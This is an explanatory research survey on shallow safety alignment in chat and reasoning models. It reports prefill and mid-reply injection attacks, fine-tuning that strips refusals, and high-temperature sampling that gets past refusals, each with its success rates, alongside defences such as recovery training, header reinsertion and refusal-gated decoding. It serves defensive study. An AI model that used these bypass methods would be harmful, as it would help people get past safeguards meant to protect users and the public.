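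When Llama 2 7B Chat's reply began with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the final output was harmful 42.1% of the time. With the first 40 tokens, this rose to 57.0%. The same model gave no harmful replies when it wrote its own opening, which supports the shallow account. But more than 40% of the outputs were still not harmful after 40 harmful tokens. Either safety training has some effect later in the reply, or the base model would often have produced something harmless too.

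Llama 2 dates from 2023, but Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine found the same weakness in recent open-weight models of all sizes (*Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, 2026).

### How a low overall risk can hide a high conditional one

Ordinary safety tests miss this weakness because they measure only the product of two probabilities, that of a harmful opening and that of continuing it harmfully. Two invented models can have the same overall risk for very different reasons:

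| | Chance of a harmful opening | Chance of continuing it harmfully | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1% | 80% | 0.8% |
| Model B | 10% | 8% | 0.8% |

When a tester sends plain requests, Model A and Model B each produce about one harmful reply in 125. Once a harmful opening is in place, Model A produces a harmful reply 80% of the time and Model B only 8%. Qi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which the first token of a harmful answer has a probability of 0 and each later token has a probability of 1 once the earlier ones are in place. The overall risk is then zero, but the model would produce the entire harmful answer if the first token were already there.

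A model can write a harmful opening without anyone supplying it. When a program samples replies at random, Model A does this about once in every 100 replies. Qi and colleagues suggest that this is why changing the sampling settings can be enough to get harmful output from a chat model.

### Why later tokens get so little safety training

Qi and colleagues give one reason for each main type of post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates replies that people have written, and people don't naturally write half a harmful answer and then refuse. The usual data therefore contains no examples of this kind of recovery, though developers can add artificial ones.

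In reinforcement learning, the model is scored only on replies it writes itself. Suppose Model A writes 10,000 replies during training. About 100 have a harmful opening and 80 of those go on to be harmful, so training has 80 bad replies to penalise. Once only about one reply in 10,000 has a harmful opening, training has almost nothing left to penalise, even if the model would still go on to write a harmful reply after 80% of such openings.

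These reasons explain why models don't learn to escape from harmful text, but not why the later words of an ordinary refusal also change so little, even though supervised fine-tuning includes every token of the refusal in the loss. Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation based on what they call autoregressive consistency, a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken.

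They define it formally. A base model has autoregressive consistency on a set of texts if, for every text in the set and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which

p(next token | earlier tokens) > 1 − ε

This means that once the text reaches position t_c, the model is almost certain of each remaining token. The definition is useful only if t_c comes early, because a position at the very end of any text would satisfy it. Lyu and colleagues assume that base models have this property on safety data, for both refusals and harmful answers.

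The next step is to work out how much a token contributes to training. Before predicting, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ), over all tokens *j* in the vocabulary

The loss for one position is −log p, where *p* is the probability of the correct token. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes as the model changes. For the correct token's logit *z*, it is

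∂(−log p)/∂z = p − 1

The negative sign means that raising the logit lowers the loss, and the size of the gradient, 1 − p, determines how strongly training raises the logit. Training on a word the model already expects therefore changes the model very little. If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.1, the size is 0.9. If it gives a later word a probability of 0.95, the size is 0.05, which is 18 times smaller.

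Lyu and colleagues extend this from one logit to the whole network in four steps.

1. Let A be the table of rates at which each token's probability changes with each logit. When the correct token has a probability above 1 − ε, the squares of all the entries in A add up to less than 2ε.
2. If a small change in the network's weights can change the logits by at most a factor *C*, it can change the probabilities at a late position by less than C√(2ε).
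3. The loss is a sum over tokens, so each late token's contribution to the gradient is less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε). Early tokens have no such limit and dominate the update.
4. After the update, the late predictions have barely moved. The model is still nearly certain of them, so the same argument applies to the next update.

The same argument applies to direct preference optimisation, where the late tokens of the harmful answer also contribute little. Training makes the whole harmful answer less likely, mainly by making its opening less likely.

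Under the resulting theorem, predictions at late positions stay within a chosen distance of the base model's after a fixed number of training steps. Besides autoregressive consistency, the theorem requires that the logits and probabilities change smoothly with the weights, the loss gradient stays below some limit, and the learning rate is small enough for the number of steps.

The last condition matters because the late predictions do move a little each time. Lyu and colleagues give a rule for how ε can grow from one step to the next:

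new ε = ε + C√(2ε) × η‖∇L‖ + (B/2) × η²‖∇L‖²

Here η is the learning rate, ‖∇L‖ is the size of the loss gradient and *B* limits how quickly the first-order rates change. Suppose ε starts at 0.01, C × η‖∇L‖ is 0.001 at every step, and the last term is small enough to ignore. Then ε can reach about 0.03 after 100 steps and about 0.65 after 1,000, when the late predictions could be quite different from the base model's. The theorem therefore covers a limited amount of training, which a long run may exceed.

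### Does the theorem fit the data?

Lyu and colleagues measured the probability that two base models, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, assigned to the actual next token in 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. The average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens, as their account predicts, but then levelled off at around 0.5, well below 1. They call this evidence for a "soft empirical analogue" of their assumption and accept that it doesn't verify the assumption itself. They also note that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, because the same thing can usually be said in several ways.

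The gap is a serious problem for the theorem, though. The squared entries of A add up to at most 0.25 for any set of probabilities, so the limit of 2ε is useful only when ε is below 0.125, meaning the correct token has a probability above 0.875. At a probability of 0.5, the limit is 1, which is four times the largest possible sum.

The simpler calculation leads to the same problem. At p = 0.5, the gradient on the correct token's logit has a size of 0.5, which is more than half its size at p = 0.1. There are also many more later tokens. A Llama 2 refusal that Qi and colleagues give as an example is 325 tokens long. If the first five tokens each had a gradient of size 0.9 and the other 320 each had a gradient of size 0.5, the totals would be 4.5 and 160. Later tokens would dominate training if their gradients all pointed in the same direction.

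They probably don't, so a weaker version of the argument may still hold. Suppose half the refusals in the training data continue "I cannot" with "help" and the other half with "assist", and the base model already gives each a probability of 0.5. A refusal with "help" pushes the logit for "help" up by 0.5, and a refusal with "assist" pushes it down by 0.5. These cancel over the whole dataset, so training leaves the predictions alone. The base model already has the right mix, even though it isn't certain of either word.

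On this view, the key factor is how far the base model's predictions are from the training data at each position, and they can be close without being nearly certain. An average probability of 0.5 can't settle the question because it could come from many tokens that the model predicts well and a few that it predicts poorly, or from moderate uncertainty everywhere. Measuring the combined gradient at each position over many refusals would be a better test.

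*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) proposes a different cause that depends only on a token's position. It argues that the longer context behind later tokens dilutes their training signal. Early tokens also influence every later prediction, so the weights that process them receive gradients from many terms of the loss. If position is the main cause, training should change the beginning of any reply most, whatever it contains, whereas if surprise is the main cause, the largest change should be wherever the base model gives the training reply a low probability.

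The surprise and position accounts predict the same result for ordinary refusals, because the surprising part comes first. Qi and colleagues found that when they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on harmful answers, the first tokens had both the highest loss and the largest gradients. That fits the surprise account but doesn't rule out an effect of position. Testing replies with a predictable opening and a surprising middle would distinguish the two accounts. Kim and Kim's training examples, in which the refusal statement comes at the end, might be a good starting point for this test.

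The format of the training replies can change this pattern. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess the user's intent and state a decision before it responds. Its predictions differ from the base model's throughout the assessment, then gradually converge with them after the decision. Predicting one token at a time therefore doesn't make shallow alignment unavoidable.

### Consistency beyond the opening

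Even if the theorem doesn't hold exactly, the tendency it starts from is real and extends beyond harmful text. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) found that in ordinary conversations, models carried errors and quirks of style from their earlier replies into later ones.

If models mostly extend the latest line of text, a safe opening shouldn't protect the rest of a reply. Lyu and colleagues found that inserting a short piece of harmful text partway through a refusal, in some cases after many tokens, led to harmful output more than 75% of the time in Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 2 9B. This happens partly because shallow alignment leaves later predictions close to the base model's, and partly because a base model follows a harmful passage with more harm wherever the passage appears.

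On the persona account, a compliant opening is evidence that the Assistant is lax. By the same reasoning, a long refusal should be strong evidence that the Assistant is strict, and a few harmful words afterwards shouldn't easily outweigh it. In these models, they usually did. The persona account can still explain this if recent text counts for much more than earlier text, or if the sudden change suggests a different speaker, but the simpler explanation is that the model continues whatever came last.

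### Competing attention heads

If continuing and refusing compete, each might depend on different parts of the network. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for such parts among the attention heads of Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B. Each layer has several heads that perform attention in parallel.

The researchers compared harmful prompts that the models usually refused with rearranged versions that they answered more often. To find the attention heads responsible for the difference in Llama, they swapped the activations of one head at a time between the two versions and measured the KL divergence of the resulting predictions. On average over 100 examples, only a few heads had much effect, and most of these were in layers 15 to 17 and 25 to 27.

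As the paper describes this step, a head with no effect would get the top score. The swap puts one head's activations from the answered version into the refused version, and the score is highest when the predictions stay close to those for the refused version. The paper may describe the swap backwards, but the later tests, in which the researchers changed the heads and looked at the replies, are stronger evidence.

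In the first of these tests, they set the output of each of the ten highest-scoring heads to zero. When this led to more harmful replies, they called the head a safety head. When it led to fewer, they called it a continuation head. They then did the opposite and multiplied the heads' outputs by five:

| Test set | Attack success rate, model unchanged | Three safety heads amplified | Three continuation heads amplified |
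|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 16.0% | 4.4% | 64.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 26.0% | 16.0% | 63.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct | 58.0% | 16.0% | 92.0% |

These figures are for Llama on the rearranged prompts. Amplifying a single continuation head raised the rate on AdvBench to 53.9%, so one head accounts for most of that effect.

The choice of heads matters. In a related method, Deng and colleagues strengthened the influence of the safety heads and subtracted that of the continuation heads while the model wrote. This lowered Llama's rate on JailbreakBench from 26% to 11%. Using random heads instead lowered it only to 24%.

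It is less clear what the heads do. The researchers named them for their effect on harmful replies, but a "continuation" head might equally help the model follow instructions of any kind. The researchers also limited replies to 32 tokens, which is enough to show whether a reply starts to comply but too short for most complete instructions, so the experiment is mainly about openings. It covers only two 7-billion-parameter models and one kind of prompt.

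The safety heads also seem to play different roles in the two models. Deng and colleagues tested this with the reply inversion task, in which an agreeable word is the correct answer to a harmful request. Llama identified 89.0% of AdvBench requests as harmful normally, 51.5% with its safety heads switched off, and 96.2% with them amplified. Qwen identified 97.1% both normally and with its safety heads switched off, but 44.6% with them amplified.

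Llama's safety heads therefore seem to help it detect harm, while Qwen's seem to push it towards refusal words, even when they are the wrong answer. Both kinds make refusal more likely in ordinary use, which fits the evidence that harmfulness and refusal have separate representations.

### What happens when further training removes the opening

If refusal depends mostly on a few early predictions, a little further training should be enough to undo it. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The model's rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two training steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. The fine-tuned model's predictions differed most from the original's at the first few tokens.

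They then tested whether protecting those tokens would preserve refusal. Their modified loss multiplies each token's usual gradient by a weight

w = 2 / (1 + (p/p₀)^β)

where *p* is the token's current probability, p₀ is its probability in the original chat model and β sets the strength of the protection. The weight starts at 1, when p = p₀, and shrinks as *p* rises. Suppose training has raised a token's probability from 0.01 to 0.5, so that p/p₀ is 50. With β = 2, the value for the second to fifth tokens, the weight is about 0.0008 and training on that token has practically stopped. With β = 0.1, the value for every token after the fifth, it is still about 0.81. The first token had an intermediate value of 0.5.

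After ordinary fine-tuning on the harmful examples, 88.9% of Llama's replies and 81.6% of Gemma's were harmful. With the modified loss, only 4.6% and 1.9% were. The modified loss also helped when the training data was harmless. Fine-tuning Llama to summarise conversations raised its rate of harmful replies to 23.4% with the ordinary loss and 3.2% with the modified one, and the summaries were almost as good. On school mathematics, however, Llama learned less with the modified loss, getting 37.4% of answers correct, compared with 41.7% with the ordinary loss.

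This is some of the best evidence for shallow alignment, because the researchers changed how training treated the first tokens and the model largely kept refusing. Training could still change the later tokens, but the model stayed safe on ordinary harmful requests because it still began its replies with a refusal.

Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, measured the opening directly in five newer or more specialised models that can write code. They listed 22 common refusal openings and added up their probabilities:

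refusal-opening probability = Σ p(opening | request), over the 22 openings

The measure leaves out refusals with unusual wording, so it is best for comparing versions of the same model. On 48 harmful requests about computer security, it averaged between 0.52 and 0.92 in the original models and between 0.03 and 0.07 after fine-tuning on 300 harmful examples. In Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, it fell from 0.86 to 0.05.

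After fine-tuning, the models' activations still differed between harmful and harmless requests. In the three models that Tian and colleagues checked, a simple classifier on the late-layer activations ranked a harmful request above a harmless one more than 97% of the time. Yet these models answered at least 97% of the harmful requests in one test. The researchers trained a new classifier for each version of each model, so the result shows that the information is still there, but not that the model uses it as before. Zhao and colleagues found similar results in general chat models.

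So far, this agrees with the shallow account. A further experiment doesn't. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder on a different set of harmful examples, all about cyberattacks, and gave it 110 harmful requests. This time the model was still fairly likely to open with a refusal, but it often didn't keep refusing:

| Probability of opening with a refusal | Requests | Replies that began as a refusal and became harmful |
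|---|---|---|
| 0.3 to 0.6 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.6 to 0.9 | 68 | 52 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 32 | 22 |

Of the 110 replies, 83 opened with a refusal and then turned harmful. The base models that Qi and colleagues tested almost never went on to produce harmful content after "I apologize, but I cannot".

The amount of training may explain the difference. Tian and colleagues used up to 600 steps on 300 examples, whereas Llama 2 lost most of its refusals within six. A short run mostly changes the first words of a reply, but a longer one can also change how the model continues after it starts to refuse. That would be consistent with the theorem, since its limit on the later predictions loosens with every step.

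Attempts to prevent the damage from fine-tuning also suggest that protecting the opening of a reply isn't always enough. Without protection, the five fine-tuned models gave harmful replies to an average of 95.1% of requests for malicious code. Keeping their first-token predictions close to the original model's on eight fixed harmful requests lowered this only to 71.9%. Training on a complete refusal to those requests lowered it to 43.3%, and doing both lowered it to 23.1%.

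These results look much worse than the 4.6% that Qi and colleagues achieved by protecting mainly the first five tokens, but the methods aren't directly comparable. Qi and colleagues restrained the early tokens of every training example, while the other method held a single prediction in place for eight requests. The original code models were also much less safe, giving harmful replies to 52.0% of the same requests on average. Even so, the first words seem to decide the rest of a reply only as long as the model still continues a refusal the way its base model would. After heavy fine-tuning on harmful answers, a model can apologise and then help anyway.

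## Refusing after the reply or the reasoning has begun

Ordinary safety training includes few examples of a model stopping partway through a harmful reply. Developers can add such examples to the training data, or, without changing the weights, they can interrupt the model while it writes and give it another chance to refuse. The same problem arises in reasoning models, because their answers depend on a long chain of thought that they write first.

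### Recovery training

Each example in recovery training has a harmful request *x*, the first *k* tokens of a harmful answer *h*, and a refusal *r*. The model conditions on the request and the harmful beginning but learns to predict only the refusal. The loss is

−log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)

When *k* = 0, this is the ordinary loss for a refusal. When *k* is larger, the refusal is an unlikely continuation, so it produces a strong training signal at positions that ordinary refusal training barely changes.

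Qi and colleagues proposed this method, and Fang and colleagues used it to train a copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct for their defence, SafeThinker. They took 256 harmful requests, set *k* to 0 half the time and otherwise drew it evenly from 1 to 100. They also included harmless requests *x′* with answers *y′* from the original model, so that the copy would keep its usual behaviour:

loss = 0.2 × [−log p(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + 0.8 × [−log p(y′ | x′)]

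After harmful openings of 10, 20 or 40 tokens, attacks on the copy succeeded 0.6% of the time, compared with 68.5% to 81.5% for the original model. All three lengths fall within the range used in training, so the result doesn't show how the copy would handle longer openings.

### Harm at the start and harm later on

Lyu and colleagues tested whether a model that learns to recover from a harmful opening can also recover from harm that appears later. They gave Llama 2 7B Chat one of three kinds of further training, each mixed with ordinary harmless examples:

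- Ordinary refusals, with the loss −log p(r | x).
- Refusals after a harmful opening of 50 tokens, with the recovery loss above.
- Refusals after 50 harmful tokens placed partway through an earlier refusal.

For the last kind, they considered 32 random positions in each refusal and trained on the one where the model was most inclined to continue the harm. They scored each position by

Φ = (average log-probability of the harmful continuation) − (average log-probability of the likeliest short refusal)

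The averages are per token. If the harmful tokens typically have a probability of 0.5 and the tokens of the most likely refusal typically have a probability of 0.1, Φ is log 0.5 − log 0.1, or about 1.6. A negative score would mean the refusal is already more likely per token than the harmful text.

The table gives attack success rates on HEx-PHI, averaged over three training runs, for harmful passages of 25 and 100 tokens.

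| Further training | Harm at the start, 25 tokens | Harm at the start, 100 tokens | Harm later, 25 tokens | Harm later, 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 75.3% | 84.3% | 76.6% | 85.8% |
| Refusals after harmful openings | 3.8% | 20.9% | 18.4% | 34.3% |
| Refusals after later harm | 6.5% | 21.2% | 2.7% | 5.9% |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model highly vulnerable. Training on harmful openings helped with later harm, but much less than training on later harm did. These last two kinds of training worked about equally well on harmful openings, with small differences that were within the variation between runs.

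The results were similar for Llama 3.1 8B but less favourable for Gemma 2 9B. After Gemma was trained on later harm, attacks using harmful openings still succeeded 13.8% to 29.2% of the time, compared with 7.1% to 22.6% after training on openings. Developers who want to guard against both harmful openings and later harm may therefore need to train on both kinds of example.

Copying might also explain the last row of the table. In the later-harm examples, part of the refusal is already in the context, and the model learns to produce that same refusal again, which it could do partly by copying. A harmful opening contains no refusal to copy, which might be why the rate is 21.2% for 100-token openings but only 5.9% for later harm. Training the model to produce a differently worded refusal would test this.

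The main results cover only attack success, so they don't show whether the training made the model refuse more harmless requests or give worse answers. A model that stopped whenever its text became alarming would do well on this test but couldn't help someone write a crime novel. Lyu and colleagues also tested four automated jailbreaks, and training on later harm lowered the success rate of the strongest from 34.5% to 2.5%. But they compared this model with the original Llama, not with the other two trained versions, so some of the improvement could come from additional refusal training of any kind.

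Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) report in *Any-Depth Alignment* that a Gemma 2 9B trained to recover from harmful openings refused 12.8% of XSTest's harmless requests, about the same as the original model's 14.0%. Llama 2 refused harmless requests more often after recovery training than before it. Recovery also weakened as the harmful opening grew longer. After 500 harmful tokens, the recovery-trained Gemma refused only 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set.

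The training was also easy to undo. Fine-tuning the recovery-trained Gemma for 50 steps on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, cut its refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%. Recovery training may therefore teach a second shallow pattern, tied to the lengths and positions in its training examples, instead of a general tendency to stop.

### Making recovery harder during training

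One way to encourage a more general tendency is to interfere with the model's internal refusal signal while it trains. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, combined recovery training with random removal of the refusal direction. At randomly chosen layers and tokens, they changed the activation *h* to

h′ = h − (h · v)v

where *v* is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. If *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 4). The loss still requires a refusal, so the model has to produce one with part of its usual signal missing.

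The harmful openings in these examples were 20 to 25 tokens long. Xie and colleagues report that the method lowered attack success by about 95% across four model families and six attacks, with little loss of ability. It might work by strengthening backup features like those Prakash and colleagues found, which become active when other features are suppressed.

### Combining the original and recovery-trained models

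SafeThinker keeps both the original model and the recovery-trained copy. A classifier first sorts each request using the original model's activations. Clearly harmful requests get a fixed refusal, and apparently harmless ones go to the recovery-trained copy. For uncertain requests, the two models write the reply together.

At each token, the program compares the two models' probabilities for a shared set of candidate tokens. If the cosine similarity is below a threshold, it uses the copy's most likely token. Otherwise it draws on a mixture,

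P = (1 − λ)p + λp′

where *p* comes from the original model, *p′* from the copy, and λ sets the copy's influence. Fang and colleagues call this step "thinking", but it is a comparison of probabilities and involves no written reasoning.

On harmful openings, attacks succeeded 3.3% to 5.5% of the time against the full system, compared with 0.6% against the copy alone. That makes sense because the classifier sent some of these cases to the joint procedure, which had attack success rates of 5.8% to 7.9% when it handled every case. The full system did better on jailbreaks that disguise the request. One that uses nested fiction succeeded 6.6% of the time against the copy and never against the full system.

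The full system lowered Llama's score on a general conversation test from 6.56 to 6.39 out of 10 and barely changed its score on school mathematics. Neither test contains harmless requests that sound dangerous, so both are poor measures of how often the system refuses by mistake. The system also needs extra memory for the copy.

### Reinserting the assistant header

Any-Depth Alignment requires no new training. It uses the assistant header, the part of the chat template that opens the assistant's turn. While the model writes a reply, a program does the following at regular intervals:

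1. It makes a temporary branch of the text so far and adds the assistant header to the end.
2. It lets the model write up to 20 tokens after the header.
3. If these tokens contain a refusal, the program stops the original reply and returns the refusal.
4. Otherwise, it deletes the branch and continues the original reply.

The token after the header starts a new turn, which is where post-training has taught the model to refuse. The harmful text is still in the context, but the model is no longer continuing its own unfinished sentence. This fits the evidence that the refusal signal forms at the template tokens.

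A second version skips the 20 tokens and applies a simple classifier to the activations at the inserted header. Zhang and colleagues trained it on 30,000 harmful and harmless conversations, sampled every 25 tokens. It was more than 99.5% accurate on held-out examples across several model families. Classifiers that used the last ordinary token of the reply were consistently less accurate, probably because that token's activations mostly help predict the next word.

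They compared these methods on Gemma 2 9B, using replies that already contained 500 tokens of harmful text:

| Defence | Refused or stopped, range over four test sets | Harmless XSTest requests refused or flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 1.3% | 14.0% |
| Recovery training | 47.0% to 61.3% | 12.8% |
| Asking the model whether its reply is harmful | 95.0% to 99.2% | 20.6% |
| Header, then up to 20 tokens | 79.2% to 93.6% | 6.2% |
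| Header, then classifier | 99.7% to 100% | 0.4% |
| Llama Guard 4, a separate classifier | 91.0% to 94.9% | 1.3% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3, a separate classifier | 95.6% to 99.6% | 8.6% |

The false-refusal figures in the last column aren't all comparable. For the defences that check a reply as the model writes it, the figure is the share of replies that a check flagged. This evidently leaves out most of the requests Gemma refuses unaided, since the header with 20 tokens scores 6.2% while Gemma alone scores 14.0%. Gemma with this defence would probably refuse between 14% and 20% of these requests, depending on how many of the flagged requests it would have refused anyway.

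Reinserting the header also worked on a commercial model, Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025. The model refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens of harmful text, but over 95% of the time with the header reinserted, even after 500 tokens. The 20-token version worked less well on models with weaker safety training, such as a distilled DeepSeek model, but the classifier version still stopped nearly all the harmful replies. As in other experiments, a model's activations contained information about harm even when the model didn't refuse.

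These results are hard to explain with the persona account. Five hundred tokens of harmful instructions should be strong evidence that the Assistant is lax, and a lax Assistant should write a harmful next turn too. In well-trained models, the link between the header and refusal evidently outweighs that evidence. Lei and colleagues found the opposite pattern with off-topic questions, where answering one greatly weakened later refusals. Post-training may have tied the header much more firmly to refusing harmful requests than to following a developer's restrictions.

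The overhead depends on the version. A classifier check takes about 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes of memory regardless of the reply's length, because it reuses the model's stored computations. A separate 8-billion-parameter classifier takes nearly 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to check a 10,000-token reply. The 20-token version generates up to 20% more tokens when it checks every 100 tokens, and up to 80% more when it checks every 25, the interval Zhang and colleagues used in their jailbreak tests.

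Frequent checks also create more chances for a false alarm. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of one, a harmless 1,000-token reply checked every 25 tokens would have a 3.9% chance of being interrupted. Checking less often reduces this risk but lets more harmful text through before the program stops the reply.

### Refusal-gated decoding

At a high temperature, a model that would normally refuse may by chance begin its reply differently, before there is any harmful text to recover from. *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026) prevents this by checking what the model would output without random sampling.

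The program starts a reply with greedy decoding and compares its first tokens with a list of known refusal openings. If the text stops matching, the program discards it and samples a reply from scratch at the chosen temperature. If the text continues to match, the program completes the greedy reply and returns it:

reply = greedy reply, if it begins as a refusal; otherwise, a new sample at the chosen temperature

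They tested seven open models of up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 requests. At a temperature of 2, ordinary sampling kept 91.9% of the refusals that the models gave under greedy decoding, and the gate raised this to 98.3%. The benefit was larger with repeated sampling. In ten ordinary samples, between 14.5% and 38.2% of the normally refused requests got at least one coherent reply that wasn't a refusal, depending on the model. With the gate, the range was 1.5% to 11.9%.

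The method works because most refusals begin the same way. Under greedy decoding, Qwen2.5 7B refused 91 harmful requests from one test set, and 87 of those refusals began with "I'm sorry, but I". For requests that the models answered, the gate added 2.2% to 4.3% to the median response time. A variant that first runs a classifier on the request's activations added at most 0.5%.

The gate introduces few new refusals, since at least 98.1% of the requests that a model would answer still get an ordinary sample. But if the model refuses a harmless request under greedy decoding, the gate makes it refuse almost every time, even though some random samples might have answered. The gate gives no protection when the greedy reply complies, and it doesn't check the rest of a reply that starts as a refusal. It would therefore give little protection with the fine-tuned code model that Tian and colleagues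 studied, which often apologised and then helped.

### Reasoning as context

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought *t* and then an answer *y*. The chain rule gives

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) × p(y | x, t)

The answer therefore depends on the reasoning in the same way as it depends on text from the user. Adding up over all the possible chains of thought gives the probability of refusal:

P(refusal | x) = Σ p(t | x) × P(refusal | x, t)

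Suppose 70% of a model's reasoning chains about a dangerous request identify the danger, and 98% of those end in refusal. The other 30% go straight to planning an answer, and only 10% of those end in refusal. The overall probability of refusal is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.1, or about 72%. If training raises the share of chains that identify the danger to 95%, the probability rises to about 94%, even though the refusal rate for each kind of chain hasn't changed.

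So reasoning can help or harm. It gives the model many tokens to work out what a request is for before committing to an answer. But it also adds text that the model tends to stay consistent with as it generates more (autoregressive consistency), so a chain of reasoning that starts planning a harmful answer tends to keep planning it.

### Losing refusal at the start of reasoning

In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where reasoning models go wrong. They studied models that DeepSeek made by training Llama and Qwen models on the output of its reasoning model R1, and compared them with ordinary chat models from the same families. At each token, they measured the refusal signal, meaning how far the activations extended along a refusal direction taken from the chat model, averaged over all layers.

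While processing a harmful request, the two models in each pair had fairly similar signals. At the first generated token, the signal stayed strong in the chat model but fell sharply in the reasoning model. Yang and colleagues call this drop "onset refusal collapse". Relative to the average size of the signal, the gap between the models widened by 189% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama pair, 100% in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen pair and 20% in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen pair.

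The drop is hard to interpret by itself. These reasoning models nearly always begin with a word like "Okay" or "Alright", even when they then refuse, so the lower signal might reflect that opening word more than a decision to comply. The size of the drop also doesn't match how many harmful requests each model answered. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had the smallest drop but answered more of them than the 8-billion-parameter Llama model (49.2% against 37.4% on StrongREJECT).

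Experiments that changed the first token give better evidence. Starting the reasoning with a single safety-related word lowered the attack success rate to 20.1% in the Qwen model and 4.5% in the Llama model. Adding the refusal direction at that token lowered it to 15.0% and 7.4%. Longer safety phrases did not consistently work better than a single word. The start of the reasoning therefore strongly affects the answer, much as the start of a reply does in an ordinary chat model.

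Yang and colleagues then trained a new token to go at this position. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted only the token's list of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers, using 1,000 examples. In the Llama model, the token lowered the attack success rate on StrongREJECT to 2.2%. A token trained the same way but placed before the user's request gave a rate of 41.9%, slightly higher than with no token.

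The token was less effective against disguised requests. On WildJailbreak, a set of such requests, the Llama model's rate fell only from 50.8% to 23.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that many jailbreaks act earlier, by changing how the model represents the request, so strengthening the refusal signal at the start of the reasoning comes too late. The token had mixed effects on ability, as the Llama model solved four fewer of the 30 problems in a mathematics competition and the Qwen model solved two more.

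### Reasoning about written rules

OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which it introduced in 2024, trains a model to reason about safety rules before it answers. A model first receives a request together with the relevant rules and writes a chain of thought that applies them, followed by an answer. A second model, which also has the rules, selects the best examples. Training then removes the rules from the context and uses the loss

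−log p(t, y | x), where *t* and *y* were sampled from p(t, y | x, rules)

The model learns to reason without seeing the rules as it would if it could see them. It is then trained with reinforcement learning, in which a judge model scores its answers against the rules. In the formula for refusal above, this training raises both the probability that the chain of thought considers the danger and the probability that such a chain leads to a suitable answer.

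Yang and colleagues' comparison includes two sets of safety training examples with reasoning. One is STAR-1, an independent set of 1,000 examples whose reasoning is based on written safety policies, and the other is SafeChain. The comparison also includes starting the chain of thought with a fixed phrase about safety. The two models are the 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on R1's output and Qwen3 8B, a reasoning model with its own safety training.

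| Treatment | R1 Llama 8B: harmful requests answered | R1 Llama 8B: over-refusal | Qwen3 8B: harmful requests answered | Qwen3 8B: over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.3% | 5.2% | 5.8% | 1.6% |
| Fixed safety phrase | 10.5% | 22.4% | 0.3% | 6.0% |
| Learned token | 2.2% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 11.2% |
| SafeChain training | 33.6% | 3.6% | 38.3% | 4.8% |
| STAR-1 training | 0.3% | 25.2% | 0.0% | 44.8% |

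The harmful requests are from StrongREJECT, and the over-refusal scores are from XSTest. Qwen3 in the first row also reasons, yet it answers few harmful requests, so reasoning doesn't have to make a model unsafe. The R1 models learned to reason by imitating another model's output, and the chat models in the earlier comparison had much more safety training, so that comparison can't separate the effects of reasoning and post-training.

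Training on reasoning about policies nearly eliminated harmful answers. It also worked best against disguised requests, with harmful-answer rates of 7.8% and 5.5% on WildJailbreak. But it sharply increased over-refusal, especially in Qwen3, where there was little harm left to prevent. Qwen3's score on a general knowledge test also fell from 82.8% to 73.1%. These results come from small models trained on 1,000 examples. OpenAI's method also uses reinforcement learning, and a judge that penalises unnecessary refusals could correct some of the over-refusal.

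Most surprisingly, training on SafeChain's examples of safe reasoning made Qwen3 more than six times as likely to answer harmful requests. The examples may have replaced Qwen3's existing safety habits with weaker ones. The reasoning in the training data evidently has to teach the model how to reach safe conclusions on new requests, not just end in them. By contrast, the fixed phrase worked very well in Qwen3 without any training, presumably because it led into safety reasoning that the model could already do.

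Reasoning is most likely to help when a model has learned to assess a request early and base its answer on that assessment. A model that has learned to reason mainly by solving problems treats a harmful request as another problem to solve, and this is when reasoning is most likely to do harm. Some models also use their reasoning to justify answering a request they should have refused, which Yang and colleagues mention as a separate cause of failure.

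Deliberation also can't help if the answer begins before the model has reasoned. OpenAI used deliberative alignment to train gpt-oss, its family of open-weight reasoning models. Zhang and colleagues found that gpt-oss refused nearly all the harmful requests in AdvBench when they sent the requests alone, but less than 10% when the reply already contained 25 tokens of a harmful answer. If those tokens replaced the reasoning, the model had no chance to consider its rules before the answer began.

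### Who can write the start of a reply?

Anthropic's programming interface let callers write the opening of Claude Sonnet 4's reply. This feature has ordinary uses, such as making a reply begin in a particular data format. Anthropic removed it in Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and according to its developer documentation, requests with a pre-written opening now return an error.

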